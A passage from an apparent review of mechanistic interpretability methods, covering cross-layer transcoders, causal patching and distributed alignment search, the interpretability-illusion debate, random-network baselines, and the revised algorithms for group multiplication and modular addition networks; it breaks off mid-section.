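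Cross-layer transcoders loosen this limit, because a latent in an early layer can supply a later layer's output. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network by hand to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). The first layer computes whether each pair differs, and the second checks whether both pairs do. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, and it predicted both layers perfectly. But under enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer latents was ever active. The first-layer latents worked as a lookup table, with one latent for each of the four inputs whose answer is "true". Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered the two steps.

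The sparsity penalty again explains the shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes, so a latent that writes equally to four layers incurs roughly √4 = 2 times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer. Four separate latents would incur four times the penalty.

The lookup table gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, so it would mislead only someone who wanted to change something inside the network. Lange and colleagues also concede that lookup tables may be infeasible when there are many more possible inputs. They found a more worrying example in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, which continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a common software licence with "sell". In a graph built from ordinary transcoders, much of this prediction comes from a general mechanism for lists of present-tense verbs, and some comes from memorisation. A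 graph built from a cross-layer transcoder suggests pure memorisation.

The latents for present-tense verbs activated on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists, and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect with an invented licence. The model therefore probably has a general step that the cross-layer graph leaves out. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and Lange and colleagues accept that the extra step may be an artefact of the ordinary transcoders. Under the two explanations, we would expect the model to handle an unfamiliar licence differently.

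### How closely replacement models match

The simplest test is to run a replacement model without error terms. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives this figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a much smaller Qwen model. The figures aren't directly comparable, because agreement depends heavily on how predictable the prompts are and would be 100% by construction if error terms were included.

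A local replacement model is guaranteed to match the original model's output, so the match is not evidence that it is faithful. It is more useful to measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the input tokens through latents. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from something other than errors. A graph that they chose as representative scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Some graphs are much worse. When a user used scrambled capital letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

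*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how much error terms can hide a mismatch between the stand-in and the model. It changed a single fact stored in a model's parameters but left the cross-layer transcoder as it was, so the stand-in was out of date on that fact. On prompts about the fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06 because the error terms compensated for most of the mismatch.

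Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to latents that activate on tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model selected the answer using attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

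To check the steps in between, Ameisen and colleagues made the same internal changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent in the original model. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because fixing attention nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one latent on the next will match the graph. Only the knock-on effects are a real test.

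Comparing Jacobians is a stricter test. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the transcoders' Jacobians seemed to match those of the 18-layer model's MLPs less closely as the transcoders grew. Sparsity limits the match, because a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the match in newer open models. For Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians was about 0.3. Latents that closely copied single MLP neurons scored about as well on their own as the whole transcoder, while the remaining latents scored only about 0.05. The remaining latents were also much less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder with a different random seed.

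They then built a replacement model from the MLPs' own most active neurons, with a small trained correction. It reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its final predictions stayed closer to the original model's. So some of what transcoders learn seems to improve the reconstruction score without mattering to the model's behaviour.

A similarity of 0.3 is weaker evidence against the transcoder than it may seem, because superposition would keep even a faithful transcoder below 1, and the test covers only very small changes. The other latents also detect things that single neurons don't. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the best detector of each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase about three quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how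 far the original model represents the concepts that only a transcoder finds, so a researcher who includes one of those latents as a step in an algorithm needs separate evidence that the model performs that step.

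## Checking an explanation by intervention

Researchers usually test whether a model performs a particular step by changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the word "mechanistic" to causal mechanisms, and the strictest definition they list excludes research without a causal claim. Interventions are stronger evidence than labels or reconstruction scores because they test what a part of the model does. But an explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong about what happens when nobody intervenes.

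### Ablation and patching

Ablation means switching off part of a model, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Suppose that, according to an explanation, one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) performs a necessary step. The model should then fail at the task without that head. If it does fail, the researcher learns that the output depended on the head, but not what the head contributed.

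If the model doesn't fail, the head may still matter, as the check for a negative count did in the bracket example. Large networks often contain backups that hide a part's role in the same way. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, ablating them one at a time makes both look useless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a "hydra effect", in which a behaviour survived through other pathways after researchers ablated components they had identified as important.

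Patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on that sentence and saves one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", substituting the saved activation. If the model now answers "Paris", the component contained information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers could use it. The two inputs should differ only in the respect under study, because a patch carries over any other differences too.

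### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from single parts of a network to the whole algorithm attributed to it. The researcher lists the algorithm's intermediate variables, proposes where the network represents each one, and makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network.

One common test task uses four objects in two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results.

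| Run of the algorithm | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A, B B | yes | yes | yes |
| A C, B D | no | no | yes |
| A A, B B, with the left variable from A C, B D | no | yes | no |

Both inputs have the answer "yes", but copying only the left variable from one to the other changes the algorithm's answer to "no". If the network follows this algorithm, copying the activation at the proposed location should also produce "no". The test is informative because an activation that stored only the final answer would leave the output at "yes".

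Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A score of 100% means the two agreed on every swap the researcher tried, but they could still differ on others.

A variable may occupy a direction or a subspace instead of a set of neurons, and nobody can try every direction by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's parameters fixed and trains a subspace until patching it produces the answers the algorithm predicts. This training can select any subspace that passes the test, including one that passes for the wrong reason.

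### A direction that carries nothing in a normal run

This can happen in a tiny network adapted from an example by Makelov and colleagues. An input *x* produces the hidden state *h* = (*x*, *x*, 0), and the output is *h*₁ + 2*h*₃, which equals *x*. The second entry also equals *x* but has no effect on the output. The output does depend on the third entry, which is zero on every input.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in parts of the state from the input 5.

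| Patch from the input 5 | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First entry | (5, 1, 0) | 5 |
| Second entry | (1, 5, 0) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Second and third entries together | (1, 5, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | 5 |

Patching along a direction changes only the state's component along that direction. The two states differ by (4, 4, 0). The direction (0, 1, 1) has length √2, so the component of the difference along it is 4/√2, and the patch adds (0, 2, 2). The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as if the direction carried *x*.

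Patching one direction within the second and third entries appears to work perfectly, but in a normal run that direction doesn't play the part this result suggests. The second entry supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the third entry, which is otherwise always zero. Patching both entries together has no effect.

Ablating the same direction doesn't reveal the problem. Removing the component along (0, 1, 1) from the state (5, 5, 0) leaves (5, 2.5, −2.5), and the output falls to 0, so a researcher would have two apparently independent confirmations. Setting only the second entry to zero is a better test. If (0, 1, 1) carried *x* to the output, the output would fall, but it stays at 5.

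Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose a name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in the layer 8 MLP, which the earlier work had not found to be involved, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output and through which the signal has to pass.

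The effect of each patch was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its unused part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

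The unused part of a direction is the part that cannot affect later computation. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated it by considering only the attention heads that determine which name the model outputs. Removing the unused part hardly changed the residual stream direction's effect but eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. DAS even found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's parameters with random numbers, so such a direction can't be evidence of anything the MLP had learned.

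They found a stronger version in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, using 40 pairs of facts. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could make the model give the other fact's answer, while patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that each such patch corresponds to a small permanent edit of the MLP's parameters. This could explain why other researchers had edited facts successfully in layers that didn't seem to store them.

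Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. When one component sends a signal to another several layers later, the MLPs in between also receive it. Each of those MLPs can usually write to the direction that the later component reads, even if it never does so in a normal run, so DAS can connect the signal to that direction through the MLP.

### Illusion or discovery

Makelov and colleagues called these results illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject that word in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and describe the results as discoveries about distributed representations.

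They argue that the tiny network really can be described in more than one way, which is easiest to see by rewriting its output:

*h*₁ + 2*h*₃ = (*h*₂ + *h*₃) + (*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃)

In a normal run, the first bracket equals *x* and the second equals zero, so on this description the direction (0, 1, 1) carries the input and the rest contributes nothing. There is no algebraic reason to prefer the original three entries to these combinations.

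Wu and colleagues also show that removing the unused part of a direction is an unreliable test. The first entry is the obvious carrier of *x*, and patching it gives 5. Its direction, (1, 0, 0), splits into (0.8, 0, −0.4), which has no effect on the output, and (0.2, 0, 0.4). Patching with the second piece alone gives 1.8, so the correct direction would fail the test. The misleading direction, (0, 1, 1), does better, giving 2.6 by the same calculation. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales each piece to length 1, but in this example both directions then give 5, so the test still can't distinguish them.

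They also object to the language model experiments. The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but reversed its choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference falls by about half while its answer stays the same. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass this test by forcing a particular answer, without representing anything about landmarks or cities in general.

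This last objection seems right, so the factual result is more a warning about training DAS on too little data than a finding about how models store facts. The GPT-2 small result is harder to dismiss, because Makelov and colleagues tested that direction on new examples. The direction's small effect is also what one would expect if the layer isn't part of the mechanism. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper.

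The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about what it means for a direction to carry a variable. If it means that changing the direction controls the output, (0, 1, 1) qualifies. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once researchers say which purpose an explanation should serve, and that is probably true for someone who only wants to steer a model.

Being able to control a model's behaviour is not enough to show how it normally reaches its answers. The rewritten formula is correct as a whole, but a report that "(0, 1, 1) carries *x*" leaves out the second bracket, which exactly compensates when the second entry becomes zero, so the report would make the wrong prediction in that case. In a real network, researchers also have a reason to prefer some descriptions over others, because layers and heads are physically separate steps of the computation. On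 the narrower question of how the model normally works, Makelov and colleagues have the better case. They recommend searching in places the signal cannot bypass, such as the residual stream, and checking how a direction produces its effect as well as whether it has one.

### States that never occur naturally

In a normal run of the tiny network, the first two entries of the state are always equal, so no input can produce (1, 3, 2) or (5, 1, 0). Even the correct patch therefore creates an unnatural state.

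Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. They tested patching an average difference between groups of inputs, inserting SAE reconstructions, and a variant of DAS. With all three methods, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than natural activations differ from each other. They also mention experiments in which researchers multiplied feature values by up to 15.

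They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive or changes behaviour in ways the test doesn't measure. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is only about the output, both patched states are acceptable, because each gives 5, as the natural state (5, 5, 0) does. If the claim is about which entry supplies the output, only (5, 1, 0) is acceptable, because its first entry contributes 5 and its third contributes 0, as in a normal run on the input 5. In (1, 3, 2), those entries contribute 1 and 4.

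Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations by adding a term to the DAS training loss that penalises it. This didn't make the interventions less accurate in a language model with seven billion parameters. They present the method as a first step. It penalises harmless divergences as well as pernicious ones.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

A larger effect is not always stronger evidence that researchers have found the right direction, though they often treat it that way. In the tiny network, patching the whole state from the input 5 into the input 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching only along (1, 1, 1) raises it to 9. The difference between the two states, (4, 4, 0), has a component of 8/√3 along this direction, so the patch adds 8/3 to every entry, and the output is 11/3 + 16/3 = 9.

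The network never outputs 9 for the input 5, so the extra 4 comes from the choice of direction. Patching the rest of the state would bring the output back down by 4. Training for the largest possible effect would still select (1, 1, 1) over the first entry, which has the correct effect.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that this holds generally, at least to a first approximation. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Earlier researchers had taken such scores as a sign that DAS finds the most important features.

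Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. This brought DAS close to the correct effect in the last state before the output across fourteen models. At most locations inside the networks, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching, including at some where whole-state patching had no significant effect.

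They recommend using whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training. This comparison would have raised doubts about the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, since patching the learned direction scored 46.7% and patching the whole activation scored −8%. The more trustworthy residual stream direction also scored higher than the whole activation, at 140.7% against 123.6%, so its training objective may have inflated its effect somewhat. But matching the whole-state result is not sufficient. In the tiny network, an objective with a target output of 5 would rule out (1, 1, 1) but still allow (0, 1, 1).

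### How many explanations can pass

The tiny network has at least two descriptions that pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues counted such descriptions in networks small enough to search. In their XOR network, they found 159 ways to locate one of two candidate algorithms in the activations, all with perfect interchange accuracy.

They then repeated the search while increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search covered only the sparser circuits. Selecting the simplest explanations still left more than one.

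Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decrease levelled off after about four gates. Language models perform many more tasks, which might reduce the number of valid explanations, but they also have many more components, which might increase it. The experiments can't show which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each, so this is limited evidence about large models.

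All of these searches restricted how an algorithm's variables could correspond to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what causal abstraction would show without such a restriction. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. The assumptions are:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
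- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The bracket example illustrates the idea behind the proof. If each of the 16 strings produces a different activation, a sufficiently complex mapping can identify the string from its activation and assign the values that any chosen algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, the mapping can select an activation that leads the network to produce the output the algorithm would give. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the mapping performs.

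Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training would find the mappings that the theorem proves exist. They used Pythia language models and the same kind of two-name sentences as the GPT-2 experiments. The algorithm they tested had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size they tried. It could also match trained models too small to have learned the task. With linear mappings, accuracy became high only as the largest model learned the task.

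Allowing only linear mappings therefore makes the test more demanding, but it also assumes that networks represent variables linearly, which may not always be true. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe this assumption. Otherwise, they recommend comparing a mapping's accuracy with its complexity. Linearity is not a complete safeguard, because (0, 1, 1) is a linear direction.

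Another experiment suggests a more useful check, which is to test the mapping on sentences whose names did not appear in its training sentences. The non-linear mapping's accuracy on these sentences was low. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. The earlier test sentences were also new to the mapping, but they reused the same names, so holding back random examples had not been enough to reveal the problem.

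### Comparison with random networks

Explanations can fit networks that have learned nothing, so an obvious precaution is to measure how well they fit such networks. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a dead salmon that seemed to respond to social emotions only because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. If someone tests 10,000 brain regions at a threshold that chance alone passes once in 1,000 tests, about ten regions will pass even in a dead fish.

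The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, SAEs and causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, scores each explanation in the same way, and counts the number *k* of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The estimated *p*-value is

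*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random copies and *k* = 0, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one random copy does as well, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. A convincing result therefore needs many more copies, which would take a lot of compute for a method like DAS that has to be trained anew for each copy.

The paper tried the test on probes, using 20 random copies. Probes on every layer of BERT detected whether a film review was positive far better than guessing would, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Probes on the final layers of a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places clearly better than probes on copies with randomised layers.

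The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. The experiment on places kept the model's trained word embeddings, which already contain some geographical information, and randomised only the later layers. This tested whether the later layers added to that information. Randomising everything would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned any geography.

Beating random networks is also "a very low bar", as the paper acknowledges. The probe that is labelled as detecting proper nesting, but actually detects equal numbers of brackets, could easily do better on the trained network than on random copies, because the trained network has learned to count brackets. That result would correctly show that training had produced something relevant, but the probe's label would still be wrong.

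The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They can then check whether one explanation is clearly best, and report the uncertainty if several are tied. A single question about `())(` will break the tie between rules A and B, while more random networks or more swaps among the 12 ordinary bracket strings won't.

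## Algorithms that were attributed and later revised

In the two best-studied mathematical tasks for small networks, later researchers have revised the attributed algorithm twice. Explanations of such networks should be fairly easy to check, because researchers can try every possible input, they understand the mathematics, and the networks have only a few hundred neurons.

### Rearranging cards

The first task is group multiplication. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. Combining with one particular member changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and (*ab*)*c* always equals *a*(*bc*).

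The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group. Suppose *a* swaps the first two cards and *b* swaps the last two. If the cards start in the order ABC, doing *b* and then *a* gives ACB and then CAB, so the product *ab* turns ABC into CAB. Doing *a* first would give BCA.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to name the product of two members of a group, *a* and *b*. Their main example was the group of rearrangements of five cards, which has 120 members and so 14,400 possible pairs (*a*, *b*). Each neuron in the single hidden layer adds a number that depends on *a* to a number that depends on *b*, then applies ReLU. The score for each of the 120 answers is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

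The algorithm they attributed to these networks uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each member so that multiplying matrices matches combining members:

1. Convert *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹, which is largest when *c* = *ab*.

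For three cards, ρ(*a*) can be a 3 × 3 grid of zeros and ones that shows which card goes where. The trace in the last step then counts the positions in which *ab* and *c* put the same card. The networks use irreducible representations, which contain no smaller representations. The corresponding irreducible representation gives this count minus one.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and concluded that it doesn't multiply matrices. A group can contain smaller groups, such as the rearrangements that leave card C in last place. If each of these is followed by the same extra rearrangement, the results form a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move C to first place. According to the paper, neurons detect that the answer is *not* in a particular coset.

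Take the coset "C is first". C ends up first if *b* puts C in some position and *a* then moves the card in that position to the front. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

| Position | Number if *a* takes the front card from there | Number if *b* puts C there |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −2 | 2 |

The sum is zero exactly when the two positions match, which means C is first. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. When either neuron is active, the network raises the scores of answers that don't put C first.

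Three cards and three positions give nine such cosets. Suppose that each pair of neurons is a perfect switch, which adds one point to every answer outside its coset whenever the correct answer is also outside it. If the correct answer is CAB, the two algorithms give these scores:

| Possible answer | Matrix algorithm | Coset algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| CAB | 3 | 6 |
| ACB, BAC or CBA | 1 | 4 |
| ABC or BCA | 0 | 3 |

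The coset score is always three points higher, so the algorithms give the same answer by the same margin. In this idealised case, no test of the network's outputs could distinguish them.

### Evidence that fitted both accounts

Much of the original evidence for the matrix algorithm also fits the coset account. In one network for five cards, Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Stander and colleagues point out that a network that counts shared cosets would show the same correlation. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to ρ(*ab*) for the larger representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55 (random guessing gives 4.79). But the coset account also implies that the network would fail without this part.

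The most direct evidence was that Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix ρ(*ab*) almost exactly from the hidden layer. But this result doesn't distinguish between the accounts for the simple card grids. Each entry in a grid is 1 if a particular card goes to a particular position and 0 otherwise, so the nine entries record which of the nine cosets contain the arrangement. A hidden layer that tracked only cosets would still contain all the information needed to reconstruct the matrix.

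Stander and colleagues looked for stored matrices and matrix multiplication but found neither, except for a representation that uses a single number, 1 or −1, to record whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. As evidence for their own account, they found that in 228 networks for five or six cards, over 99% of neurons had values that clustered at least partly by coset, and most clustered almost perfectly. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights (average correlation 81%), while neurons for different cosets of the same type had unrelated weights.

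They then tested the coset account with interventions, and every result matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group formed by these remainders contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so the coset account can't apply. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

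| Change to the network | Five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the input weights for *a* and *b* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets of weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change, replacing ReLU(*s*) with |*s*|, also reduced the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had pointed out that the matrix account did not predict this improvement. Wu and colleagues found a simpler reason for it. ReLU(*s*) equals (*s* + |*s*|)/2, and the *s*/2 parts cancel when the neurons are summed, so using |*s*| merely doubles the useful signal. The coset account's success on the interventions was therefore weak evidence for it, even though the interventions could have refuted it.

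### An account that includes both

In the example neuron, the numbers 2, 0 and −2 were arbitrary, since any three different numbers would cancel in the same cases. The coset account doesn't specify which numbers the network uses, or whether different neurons use the same ones. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks the numbers come from a single geometric arrangement.

For three cards, imagine an equilateral triangle with one corner for each card. Every rearrangement then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. For four cards the shape is a tetrahedron, and for five it has five corners in four-dimensional space. The network uses one direction *d* through this space, and each neuron's numbers are the positions of the corners along that direction. The score of an answer *c* is

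score(*c*) = −Σ *p*·ρ(*c*)*q* × ReLU(*p*·ρ(*a*)*d* − *d*·ρ(*b*)*q*)

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners *p* and *q*. The ReLU term is a coset neuron. The factor *p*·ρ(*c*)*q* is largest when *c* moves corner *q* to corner *p*, so an active neuron lowers the scores of exactly those answers most. Because all the neurons share the same *d*, the score depends only on how *c* differs from the correct answer, and the network is equally confident on every question.

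This account explains both earlier findings. The neurons' numbers are combinations of the entries of ρ, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. It also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a result that Chughtai and colleagues had reported but could not explain. The more frequently learned representation needs fewer neurons. Its smallest suitable set of points has 5 members, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 members and needs at least 100 neurons.

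Wu and colleagues also tried to turn each explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. They got no guarantee from the coset account for any of their networks, while the new account let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100. They caution that failing to get a guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because their method of constructing guarantees may have been too pessimistic. But they found that many of the networks without a guarantee did depart from the new account. In some, the neurons didn't share one direction. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

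The matrix account was therefore right about which mathematical objects describe the weights, but it did not explain how the ReLU layer combines them. The new formula has no separate step that multiplies ρ(*a*) by ρ(*b*). The coset account correctly described what individual neurons detect but not how they work together, although Stander and colleagues had described their networks as completely reverse-engineered.

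He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove part of this picture in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They show that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, in the same simplified form that Wu and colleagues had found. The proof covers networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU, and that train on every possible question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes trained networks as computing the product with a subset of the irreducible representations. That is accurate as a broad description, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the network multiplies matrices.

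### The clock and the pizza

Clocks use addition modulo 12, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It learned to place the numbers around several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* is at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113.

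They concluded that the network adds angles using trigonometric identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. The main network used five frequencies. Adding up this formula over the five explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. The loss even fell, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, when the researchers replaced the scores with the formula's approximation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved it. Chughtai and colleagues later showed that this is a special case of their matrix algorithm, with a rotation matrix for each number.

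Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that some very similar networks seemed to use a different one. This other algorithm, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 10 + 10 both equal 8, and their midpoints are the points 4 and 10, on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 8 lie on the line through these two points, so the network can identify the sum from the line.

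To do this, it has to treat opposite points alike, which requires only absolute values. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is approximately cos 2*t*, and ReLU neurons can easily compute the left side. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which is harder for ReLU neurons but possible with attention. The two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

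The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the score of the correct answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are, as the following pairs with a sum of 8 on a 12-hour clock show:

| Inputs | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The pizza algorithm therefore gives every answer a score of zero. Networks can get round this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a pizza network that added modulo 59, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together did so 91.4% of the time.

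When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network differed from a standard transformer only in having fixed, uniform attention. When they gradually changed this design into the standard one, the results switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Both algorithms also applied to only a minority of networks, since clean circles appeared in about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task and in 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers.

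### Revising the revision

At this point the clock algorithm seemed to describe some networks and the pizza algorithm others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) challenges this account too. It reports that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In one pizza network, a group of neurons favours answers about four apart (59/15 ≈ 3.93). Other groups favour answers with different spacings, and all the groups together single out one answer.

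Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks. For each frequency, the inputs to its MLP neurons filled a flat disc, as in the pizza network, rather than lying on the circle of summed angles that the clock algorithm requires. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the inputs' variance at each frequency.

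The reason seems to be that the neurons in both kinds of network simply add two waves:

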